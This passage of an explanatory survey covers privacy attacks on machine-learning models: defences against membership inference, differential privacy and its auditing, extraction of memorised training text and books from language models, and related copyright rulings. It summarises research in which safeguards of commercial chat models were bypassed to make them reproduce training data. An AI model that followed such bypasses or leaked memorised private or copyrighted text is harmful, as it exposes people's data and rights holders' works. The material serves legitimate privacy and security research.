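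This attack matters to anyone who relies on differential privacy with a large ε. The usual training method limits each record's gradient and adds noise. This guarantees a limit on the leak even in the worst case, in which one record alone moves a certain weight and the attacker sees every step. Many developers assumed that real leaks would be far below that limit, so they accepted values of ε above 8. With the tampered model, Feng and Tramèr measured a leak close to the limit, although their attacker saw only the finished model. A large ε may still prevent someone from reconstructing an unknown photograph, as Balle and colleagues found. But if the starting model came from an untrusted source, a large ε can't be relied on to hide whether a particular patient's record is in the data.

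## Defences: guarding data, limiting outputs and differential privacy

Tabassi and colleagues recommend defending against data access attacks with traditional access control, such as encrypting the stored data. A contractor who copies encrypted patient records can't read them without the key. But the training program still has to read the records, so anyone who controls that program can read them too.

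Encryption also does nothing about an outside user who trains shadow models on records from other hospitals, since he never touches this hospital's database.

### Computing on encrypted data

Secure multiparty computation is a cryptographic method that lets two hospitals train a model together without sharing records. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. Shokri and colleagues pointed out that these methods don't change the training algorithm, so the finished model is as vulnerable as one trained without them.

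Tabassi and colleagues listed homomorphic encryption alongside differential privacy as a defence against inference-stage attacks. They said it protects "each individual input". If a doctor sends a patient's record to an online model, the company hosting the model never sees the record. But this doesn't protect the patients in the training set, because the user who sent the query decrypts the answer and can still study the confidence scores. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues left homomorphic encryption out of their list of defences against privacy attacks.

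### Blurring the confidences

Shokri and colleagues tested several ways of returning less information. None changed the model's accuracy or did much to stop the attack.

| What the model returns | Attack's accuracy, shopping records | Attack's accuracy, hospital stays |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 confidences | 92% | 83% |
| The three highest | 92% | 83% |
| Only the highest | 89% | 82% |
| All, rounded to one decimal place | 89% | 81% |
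| All, flattened with a temperature of 20 | 84% | 76% |

In the last row, the model divides its scores by a temperature of 20 before it turns them into confidences. With two classes, this lowers a confidence of 0.98 to 0.55. The log-odds fall from 4 to 0.2, so an attacker who knows the temperature can multiply them by 20 and recover the original confidence, unless rounding has removed too many digits.

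In *MemGuard*, Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019) chose the noise more carefully. An attack model is a classifier, so they used adversarial examples to fool it.

1. The defender trains his own attack model to separate members from non-members.
2. For each query, he looks for a change to the confidences that leaves this attack model undecided. The confidences must still add up to 1, and the top class must stay the same.
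3. He applies the change with a certain probability, which keeps the average distortion within a budget. A repeated query always gets the same answer, so an attacker can't average the noise away.

The defender doesn't know the real attacker's model, but relies on transferability to fool it too. On location check-ins, the best attack was 81% accurate without the defence. With it, every attack that Jia and colleagues tried fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. The defence changed the confidence scores by an average total of about 0.8 across all classes. A change of that size could turn confidences of 0.90 for a hip replacement and 0.05 for a knee replacement into 0.50 and 0.45. The predicted label would still be hip replacement, but a doctor would no longer see a clear prediction.

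Within a year, two papers had reversed most of MemGuard's gain. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports attacks with an accuracy of 69.1% on the defended location model and 74.2% on a defended hospital model, compared with 50.1% and 50.3% for Jia and colleagues' attacks. Most of the original attacks took no account of the defence. Guessing that a record was in the training data whenever the model classified it correctly would have scored 68.7% and 74.2%, so MemGuard had hidden nearly all the membership information except what the labels revealed.

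*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* reports that attacks from 2020 extracted more information from labels by altering a record and checking whether its label changed. It also reports that MemGuard had no effect on these attacks because the defence never changes a label.

| Data | Confidence attack, no defence | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
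| Purchases | 86.1% | 50.0% | 87.4% |
| Texas hospital stays | 84.0% | 50.0% | 80.3% |
| Locations | 92.6% | 50.0% | 89.2% |

The paper recommends comparing any attack on a defended model's confidences with the baseline of flagging every correctly classified record. If the attack does worse, the defence is probably just masking the confidences. Limiting the number of queries is not a reliable fix, since an attacker can open several accounts. The image attacks cost about $0.25 per record, and even with fewer than 100 queries they were 4 percentage points more accurate than that baseline.

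### Reducing overfitting

Regularisation covers measures against overfitting, such as a penalty on large parameters. Shokri and colleagues found that a moderate penalty improved both the model and its privacy.

| Penalty | Shopping: model's accuracy | Shopping: attack's accuracy | Hospital: model's accuracy | Hospital: attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% | 55% | 83% |
| Moderate | 72% | 77% | 56% | 66% |
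| Strong | 63% | 53% | 35% | 52% |

The moderate penalty is worth using for accuracy alone, but a lot of information still leaks. The strong penalty almost stops the attack but makes the hospital model much less useful.

Adversarial regularisation, a more elaborate method, trains the model against an attack model and rewards it when the attack fails. Its inventors reported an attack accuracy of 51.6% on shopping records, but *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* reports 59.5% using simple thresholds. In the same paper, early stopping, which just ends training sooner, held the attack to 59.2%. Both methods lowered the model's accuracy by about the same amount, from 80.9% to between 76% and 77%, so adversarial regularisation offered no advantage over early stopping.

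Some measures against overfitting can help an attacker. Training a small CIFAR-10 classifier on shifted copies of each picture raised its accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened attacks on the original pictures. But the model had also learned the shifted copies, so a label-only attack that submitted such copies became stronger. In the same paper's comparison of defences, only a strong regularisation penalty and differential privacy consistently reduced leakage, and both greatly reduced accuracy.

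Jebreel and colleagues later found that a well-regularised model can leak very little on average. But regularisation does not guarantee any particular patient's privacy, and the model may leak more about a patient with a rare condition.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy provides such a guarantee. Let A be a training algorithm that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

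Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in S] + δ

The simpler version of the definition has δ = 0. A small δ allows rare failures, but it has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. With 10,000 patients and a δ of 1/10,000, the hospital could publish each record in full with a probability of 1/10,000, exposing one patient on average, and still satisfy the definition.

The guarantee covers anything someone later does with the model, as long as they don't go back to the data. It weakens predictably when a person has several records. With δ = 0, k records multiply ε by k. Researchers disagree on whether "differ in one record" means replacing a record or adding or removing one, so values of ε from different papers aren't always comparable.

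### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Researchers proposed it in 2013, and in 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues made it practical for neural networks. Each training step works like this:

1. The developer picks a random batch of records and calculates a separate gradient for each one.
2. He shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, which is called clipping.
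3. He adds up the gradients and adds random noise to each number in the total. The noise has a standard deviation of σ × C.
4. He divides by the batch size and updates the parameters as usual.

Suppose C is 1 and an unusual patient has the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5. Clipping reduces it to (0.6, 0.8). If σ is also 1, the noise added to each number is about as large as this patient's entire contribution, so it is hard to tell from the total whether the patient was in the batch. But if 1,000 patients each have the clipped gradient (0.6, 0.8), their total is (600, 800) and the noise barely changes it. The model can therefore learn common patterns without revealing much about any one person.

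Each training step leaks a little information about the data, and the developer adds up these leaks mathematically to get the total ε. More noise lowers ε, and more steps raise it.

### What a given ε allows

The definition directly limits every membership attack. Let S be the set of models for which the attacker would flag the neighbour as a member. If the hospital trained on the neighbour's record, the probability of getting a model in S is the attack's true positive rate. If it trained without the record, the probability is the false positive rate. So

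true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

This holds even if the attacker has the model's parameters and knows every other record. The table shows the limit at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit from this formula |

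In the earlier example, 1,000 of the city's 100,000 people are in the training set. At ε = 1, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% would on average flag about 99 outsiders and fewer than three members, so his list would be of little use. At ε = 8, the same formula limits the share of members he can flag to 298%, which is no limit at all. Applying the definition to the people he doesn't flag gives a limit of 99.97%, which would still allow him to flag almost every member.

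Many real systems use values in this range or above. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of the 2020 US census, which used an ε of 19.61, corresponding to a factor of about 330 million.

### Why a large ε can still help

Models trained with a large ε often resist known attacks much better than the formula requires. This is partly because the guarantee must cover the worst case, whereas the outside user sees only the finished model's answers and most patients' records don't stand out. Clipping and noise also reduce overfitting. Balle and colleagues found that training with even a large ε stopped their reconstruction attack.

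However, a failed attack is weak evidence of privacy. In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea trained a classifier of clothing images with clipping but no noise, which gives no privacy guarantee. An existing attack did so badly against this classifier that its results were consistent with an ε of just 0.11. Feng and Tramèr later showed how tampering with the starting model brings the real leak close to the theoretical limit. A large ε is therefore a reasonable extra precaution, but the hospital shouldn't present it as a guarantee.

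### The cost in accuracy

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, cite results up to 2022 for differentially private training on CIFAR-10. The best classifier was 60% accurate with ε at about 1. Exceeding 80% required an ε of about 8, while ordinary training reaches more than 99%. Starting from a model trained on public data makes the loss of accuracy much smaller. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, combining this pretraining with differentially private training gave the best balance of privacy and accuracy.

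When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, the 1-billion-parameter model was the largest open language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that it has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in 9 billion. To reduce the effect of the added noise, each of its 100,000 training steps used a batch of about 518,000 text sequences.

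| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019. Privacy doesn't explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older data and design. In return, the researchers detected no memorised text when they prompted VaultGemma with about a million passages from its training data, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some.

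VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person. In a blog post, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can learn one that appears in many. The training mix could include the same document up to seven times, and for text repeated that often, ε would be 14 and the factor about 1.2 million. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting each user's data as a whole would be better where developers know which data belongs to whom.

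Private training can also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model with 6 billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, then had it write articles from their titles. They used another model to check what share of the generated claims the real articles supported.

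| Training | Articles on AI | Articles on science |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

The AI articles covered products too new for the original model to know. With ε at 8, fine-tuning on them brought no measurable gain in accuracy. The differences are small, and the difference between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 on the AI articles was not consistently significant. But human raters also judged the private model's claims less well supported. The private model left out facts it had failed to learn and also generated false ones. A hospital that wants a model to draft discharge summaries would need to check for false facts.

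Despite these drawbacks, Google is encouraging companies to fine-tune models with differential privacy. In the talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) demonstrated the process with the software behind VaultGemma. Fine-tuning this way protects only the company's own data. The VaultGemma report warns that the original model may already have memorised private text from the web.

### Turning the attack into a measurement

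A developer can make a mistake in the code or the mathematics and claim a smaller ε than the real one. Anyone can check by running the membership limit backwards. Ignoring δ,

ε ≥ ln(true positive rate / false positive rate)

Privacy auditing uses attacks to check the ε that a developer claims. If an attack finds 20% of members with a false positive rate of 1%, ε must be at least ln(20), or about 3.0, so a developer who claimed an ε of 1 is wrong.

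Jagielski and colleagues made such tests much stronger by planting records designed to remain noticeable after clipping:

1. The auditor trains many models on the normal data and many on a version with k planted records.
2. He counts how often a test for the planted records comes out positive in each group.
3. He adjusts both rates for chance, takes the logarithm of their ratio and divides it by k.

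Their lower limits on ε were about ten times as high as earlier attacks could establish, and within about a factor of ten of the theoretical upper limit. The method needs many models, because their number restricts how high a lower limit it can prove. Even a perfect attack on 500 models of each kind shows only that ε is at least 4.5, with 99% confidence.

*Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) cut the number of training runs needed for an audit to two. An auditor who can see every update can treat each step as a separate test, because DP-SGD adds the same known kind of noise each time. The estimates come close to the theoretical ε, and the method can expose bugs in the code.

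Vassilev and colleagues describe a method from the same year, by Thomas Steinke and colleagues, that needs only one run. The auditor creates artificial records, known as canaries, and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set. After training, he guesses how the coins landed. With ε at 1 and δ at 0, each guess has at most a 73% chance of being right, since e/(1 + e) = 0.73. If he gets 90 out of 100 right, the claimed ε is almost certainly false, because if it were true, he would do that well in fewer than one in 5,000 audits.

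Auditors who see only the finished model's outputs used to get much lower estimates. Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, narrowed the gap by choosing worst-case starting parameters, which the guarantee must also cover. For models with a theoretical ε of 10, they measured 6.48 on handwritten digits and 4.96 on CIFAR-10 with the full data sets, and about 7 on samples of 1,000 records. These results suggest that the theory is less pessimistic than the earlier estimates implied.

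Auditing has since become a routine check on new methods. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), for instance, tests four published variants of DP-SGD against the guarantees they claim, using 10,000 trials for each result. Vassilev and colleagues recommend auditing alongside theoretical analysis. An audit can prove that a claim is false, but a low measured ε may only mean that the attack was weak.

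Modi and colleagues added a filter to DP-SGD that drops records that look like outliers during training. The theoretical guarantee stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed, but the measured ε fell to about 0 in many tests. They acknowledge that either the method is more private or current audits can't detect the leak. The filter may also drop the records of real patients with rare conditions. Modi and colleagues found only mild harm to minority groups, provided the groups were large enough or the filter removed few records.

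### What differential privacy leaves unprotected

As Ateniese and colleagues argued, differential privacy doesn't hide properties of the whole training set. It also doesn't hide what the model does. If the hospital trains a logistic regression with DP-SGD, the noise affects the parameters, but the trained model adds no noise to its answers. A buyer can still use those answers to solve for the parameters, using Tramèr and colleagues' method. His copy carries the same privacy guarantee as the original, so the patients are no worse off, but the hospital no longer has the only copy of its model.

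Providers can make it harder to copy a model by limiting the number of queries or looking for suspicious patterns in them. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get around both defences.

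## Training text recovered from language models, 2019 to 2026

Most attacks on classifiers start with a record and test whether the model was trained on it. With a language model, an attacker can sometimes recover the record itself. If a hospital trains a language model on discharge letters, a user who types the first line of a letter may get the rest back word for word. Model inversion would produce only a typical example of a class.

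### How generated text can be evidence

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the text so far. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Training a language model raises the probability it assigns to each token in the training text, given the tokens before it. Most of what the model learns is general, such as grammar and common facts. It also learns some passages exactly, which researchers call memorisation. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorised passage.

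An exact match of 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, is strong evidence that a passage was in a model's training data, as long as the text isn't unusually predictable and the prompt didn't supply it. If a model gives each correct token in an unfamiliar letter a probability of 20%, the chance of generating 50 of them in a row is 0.2⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁵. If it has memorised the letter and gives each token 99%, the chance is about 60%.

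### Planted secrets and exposure

In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured memorisation by planting random secrets in the training data, such as "The random number is 281265017". After training, they ranked the planted number among all numbers of the same length by the probability the model gave each one. They then calculated

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

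Suppose a model is trained on hospital notes that contain a four-digit door code. Of the 10,000 possible codes, the model ranks the real one fifth most likely, so its exposure is log₂ 10,000 − log₂ 5 = 13.3 − 2.3 = 11.0. A randomly chosen code that wasn't in the training data would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of ranking in the top five. The highest possible exposure is 13.3, which means the real code ranks first and an attacker who tries the likeliest codes first will guess it on the first attempt.

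A translation model fully memorised a planted secret that appeared four times in its training data. Researchers also extracted three real credit card or social security numbers, each in under an hour, from a model trained on emails from the energy company Enron. Memorisation began early in training, before the models overfitted. The usual measures against overfitting didn't prevent it, but differential privacy did.

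### Hundreds of passages from GPT-2

Planting secrets in a model requires control over its training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), by Carlini and colleagues, showed what an outsider without that control could recover from GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on web text.

1. They generated 600,000 samples, using three methods to produce 200,000 each.
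2. They ranked each group with six membership scores. The simplest was the probability that GPT-2 gave the text, but this favoured dull repetition. Better scores compared GPT-2's probability with a smaller model's, or with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink the text.
3. They took 100 samples from each of the 18 rankings, giving 1,800 candidates.
4. They searched for the candidates online, and OpenAI helped check them against the training data.

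About a third of the 1,800 candidates (604) contained memorised text. For the best ranking method, 67% of the candidates it selected did. Of the memorised passages, 46 named people outside the news and 32 included contact details. Some passages came from a single document, though they were often repeated within it.

The comparison with a smaller model serves the same purpose as calibration in later membership tests. Membership scores helped sort text the model had already generated here, but Hayes and colleagues later found that these scores don't correlate with how easily a passage can be extracted.

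### Size, repetition and deduplication

Later studies usually gave a model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that larger models memorised more, and that passages were easier to extract when they were repeated in the training data or when the prompt was longer. A model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the test passages from 50 tokens of context and 65% from 450. The researchers deliberately included many repeated passages in the test set, so these figures are far above the rate for the training data as a whole, which they estimated at 1% or more.

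GPT-2, which had different training data, completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on them. So some of the 40% was probably predictable text or text that both models had seen.

Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Katherine Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that models trained on deduplicated text output memorised passages about a tenth as often. Their original web data contained one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. Hospital records contain similar duplication if doctors paste the same patient history into every new note.

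### Chat models

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes two ways to estimate how much training text an attacker could recover. Tests that use the real beginnings of training passages give a loose upper bound, and attacks that don't use them give a loose lower bound. Both at first recovered very little from chat models. Developers had trained these models to converse and to refuse some requests, so the models tended to reply to half a sentence rather than complete it.

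In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 different passages of training text from ChatGPT for about $200. They did this by bypassing its chat training, which had mostly hidden the memorised text rather than removed it. OpenAI hadn't published its training data, so the researchers counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens exactly matched a huge collection of web text they had assembled. The longest match was just over 4,000 characters.

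### Books in open-weight models

Average extraction rates are a poor guide to how much of any particular work can be extracted. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models for memorized text from 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training.

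The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they took 100 tokens and calculated the probability that the model would continue the first 50 with exactly the next 50. They could do this without generating text because they had the models' parameters. They counted a continuation as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

The table shows how much of two books was in continuations that met higher thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its Llama models.

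| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
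| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. When given the first few words of the *Harry Potter* book, it also generated nearly the whole text.

To check for false positives, they ran the test on Phi 4, a Microsoft model that hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books. From a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates, Phi 4 reproduced only widely quoted passages, such as Bible verses. They also tested Llama models on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the 0.1% threshold.

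### Books from commercial models

Researchers can't calculate these probabilities for a model they reach only through a company's service. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, instead gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request without a bypass.

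Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduced in order within long matching blocks. They joined matches separated by a few words that differed, but counted only the words that matched and discarded any block with fewer than 100 matching words. Here are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest block, in words | Cost of continuing the book |
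|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table can't be used to rank the models by risk. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but it may still have memorised the rest. Even the 4.0% recovered from it is about 3,200 words.

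Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, two of them still under copyright in the US. Most of the other runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. All four models failed the first step on a novel published in July 2025, after they were trained.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about their results on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing them. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, though the researchers don't say that their report was the reason. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

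### Memorised, predictable or supplied by the prompt

A chatbot told to "Repeat after me", followed by the first line of a novel, will reproduce the line whether or not it has memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example, involving an earlier method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model output a chosen sentence. On Llama 2, the method found such a prompt for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

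They therefore propose running every extraction test on similar text that the model can't have seen. If N unseen passages go through the same test and k of them score at least as high as the suspect passage, then the chance of an unseen passage doing so well is at most about

(k + 1) / (N + 1)

With 999 unseen passages and k = 4, this is 0.5%. The result is reliable only if the two kinds of text are closely matched.

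One test compared how often OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, could complete 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 from articles dated after that set. The model completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and an estimated 1.84% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction at that length could be ordinary prediction. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from one passage that turned out to be in the training data.

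Some researchers have argued that extraction is poor evidence of memorisation because models can complete text that wasn't in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that those studies overlooked near-copies of the text in the training data. They also reject the comparison with a monkey at a typewriter, which would eventually produce any book. They judge memorisation by how many attempts a model needs to produce a text, compared with how many it needs for similar text that wasn't in its training data.

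The test for books compared older titles with new ones by the same author, such as *The Hunger Games* with its 2025 prequel. The threshold for memorisation was the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave any passage in the new book, after quotations from older works were removed. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

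Much of this memorised text cannot practically be extracted. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ can count as memorised, but generating it at 1,000 attempts a second would take more than twice the age of the universe. With up to 100,000 attempts per passage, an attacker could expect to recover only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim. Cooper and colleagues want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that is both memorised and feasible to generate.

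In the most sharply disputed study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) bypassed the safeguards of three commercial models and reported recovering up to 85% to 90% of some books. They gave each model a detailed summary of a passage, collected 100 answers and counted a word of the book as recovered if it was part of a match at least five words long.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that a five-word match is far shorter than the usual 50 tokens and that the summaries in the prompts may supply the answer. If a book contains the sentence "Anna and Tom walked down to the harbour", and the summary mentions that Anna and her brother Tom decide to walk down to the harbour, a good model could write the original sentence without having memorised it. Liu and colleagues discard matching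 text that shares five or more consecutive words with the prompt, but these two sentences share only four, so this match would not be discarded.

Liu and colleagues did test for chance matches, by comparing books with text that the models had generated for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, compared with 35.2% and 48.5% in their main experiments. This comparison doesn't answer Cooper's second objection, because a summary of one book can't supply the wording of another. Cooper wanted them to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. Liu and colleagues also report that summaries that revealed more of a passage did not lead to noticeably longer matches, which is some evidence against leakage but doesn't replace that test.

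A later version of the paper breaks coverage down by the length of the matching runs. In the experiments with an average coverage of 48.5%, about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, which is roughly 3% of an average book. But for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, runs of 50 or more words in GPT-4o's answers covered 68.9% of the text. The long runs are good evidence that some models have memorised large parts of some books, but the overall coverage percentages are much weaker evidence of this for most other books.

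Cooper also doubts that anyone would use this method instead of buying a book. He estimates that the tests on GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500 for 81 books, and they produced fragments that only someone with the original could put in order. He published the critique because people involved in copyright lawsuits, or planning them, wanted to cite the study.

### Memorised text in court

In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. If a model does contain copies, its developer may be liable wherever it distributes the model, even if the training was legal where it took place. A court could also order the developer to destroy the model.

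Two US rulings in 2025, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, held that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. In neither case had the authors shown that the model could reproduce substantial parts of their books. The book tests by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues contradict the claim that models contain only statistics about their training data. But they also make it harder for authors to sue as a group, because a model may contain almost all of one author's novel and hardly any of another's. The results for *Sandman Slim* would do little to help its author, Kadrey, the named plaintiff in the case against Meta.

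European courts issued conflicting rulings within a week of each other. On 4 November 2025, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was itself an infringing copy. The judge found that the model "does not itself store the data on which it was trained". Liu and colleagues suggest that evidence of stored copies might have changed the outcome.

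On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights organisation, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers were both infringing copies. As of January 2026, the ruling was under appeal.

The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, a US company whose model generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Atemlos", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young" (n-tv, *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen*, 2026). The court found four infringements: copying the songs for training in the US, memorising them in the model, offering the model to the public, and generating the outputs (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). It compared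 the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. It applied US law to the training and rejected Suno's fair use defence, partly because the company had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs. Suno must pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026) and may not generate close imitations of the six songs without permission (The Munich Eye, *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA*).

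A developer can also be liable for a model's answers without a finding that the model stores a copy. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's top court thinks Google may be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. Such opinions don't bind the court. In London, Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, though the ruling will leave some issues open, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

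## Membership tests on language models, 2023 to 2026

A language model can learn from a letter or a news article without being able to repeat it, so extraction misses much of what a model trained on. A membership test checks only whether the text was in the training data. LiRA uses dozens or hundreds of shadow models, which is practical for a small image classifier. But pretraining a large language model is very expensive and can involve trillions of tokens, and every shadow model would need its own pretraining run.

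In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) gave two more reasons why the old methods seemed impractical. Developers rarely say what they trained on, so an attacker can't collect similar data for shadow models. Pretraining also usually uses each text only once, whereas fine-tuning often repeats texts several times, so pretraining texts should be harder to detect.

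### Scores that need no shadow models

Attackers turned to scores they could calculate from the target's own token probabilities. The simplest is the loss, the average of −ln(p) over the tokens in the text. Another, already used in the extraction attack on GPT-2, adjusts for repetitive text by dividing the loss by the text's size after compression with zlib.

Shi and colleagues introduced a third score, Min-K% Prob, which averages ln(p) over only the least likely k% of tokens, with k usually set to 20. An unseen text tends to contain a few words to which the model gives very low probability, and training on the text tends to raise those probabilities.

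Suppose the outside user tests two ten-token sentences on a hospital's language model.

| | Unusual sentence | Routine sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Eight of 0.5, two of 0.02 | Eight of 0.28, two of 0.2 |
| Loss | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Compressed size | 50 bytes | 35 bytes |
| Loss divided by size | 0.027 | 0.038 |
| Min-K% Prob | −3.9 | −1.6 |

Loss does not distinguish the two sentences. The zlib score marks the unusual sentence as more likely to be training data, because its loss is low for text that is hard to compress. Min-K% Prob instead marks the routine sentence, which contains no surprising words. The Min-K% Prob result may be wrong, because *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the method tends to flag unseen text made up of common words.

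Another score subtracts the text's loss under a second published model from its loss under the target model. The second model takes the place of a shadow model, although the attacker didn't choose its training data. A further score compares the text's loss with the losses of slightly altered copies.

Shi and colleagues tested these scores on WikiMIA, a benchmark they built from Wikipedia articles about events. The members were 394 articles from before 2017, and the non-members were 394 articles from 2023 or later, which the models could not have seen. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the loss.

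"Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models" used Min-K% Prob to look for pirated books in GPT-3's training data. The researchers set the threshold by comparing excerpts from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised with excerpts from 50 books published in 2023, and got an AUC of 0.88. At that threshold, the test flagged more than half of the excerpts in nearly 90 of 100 books from the Books3 collection. The researchers called this strong evidence that GPT-3 had trained on the books.

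### Tests that detected the date

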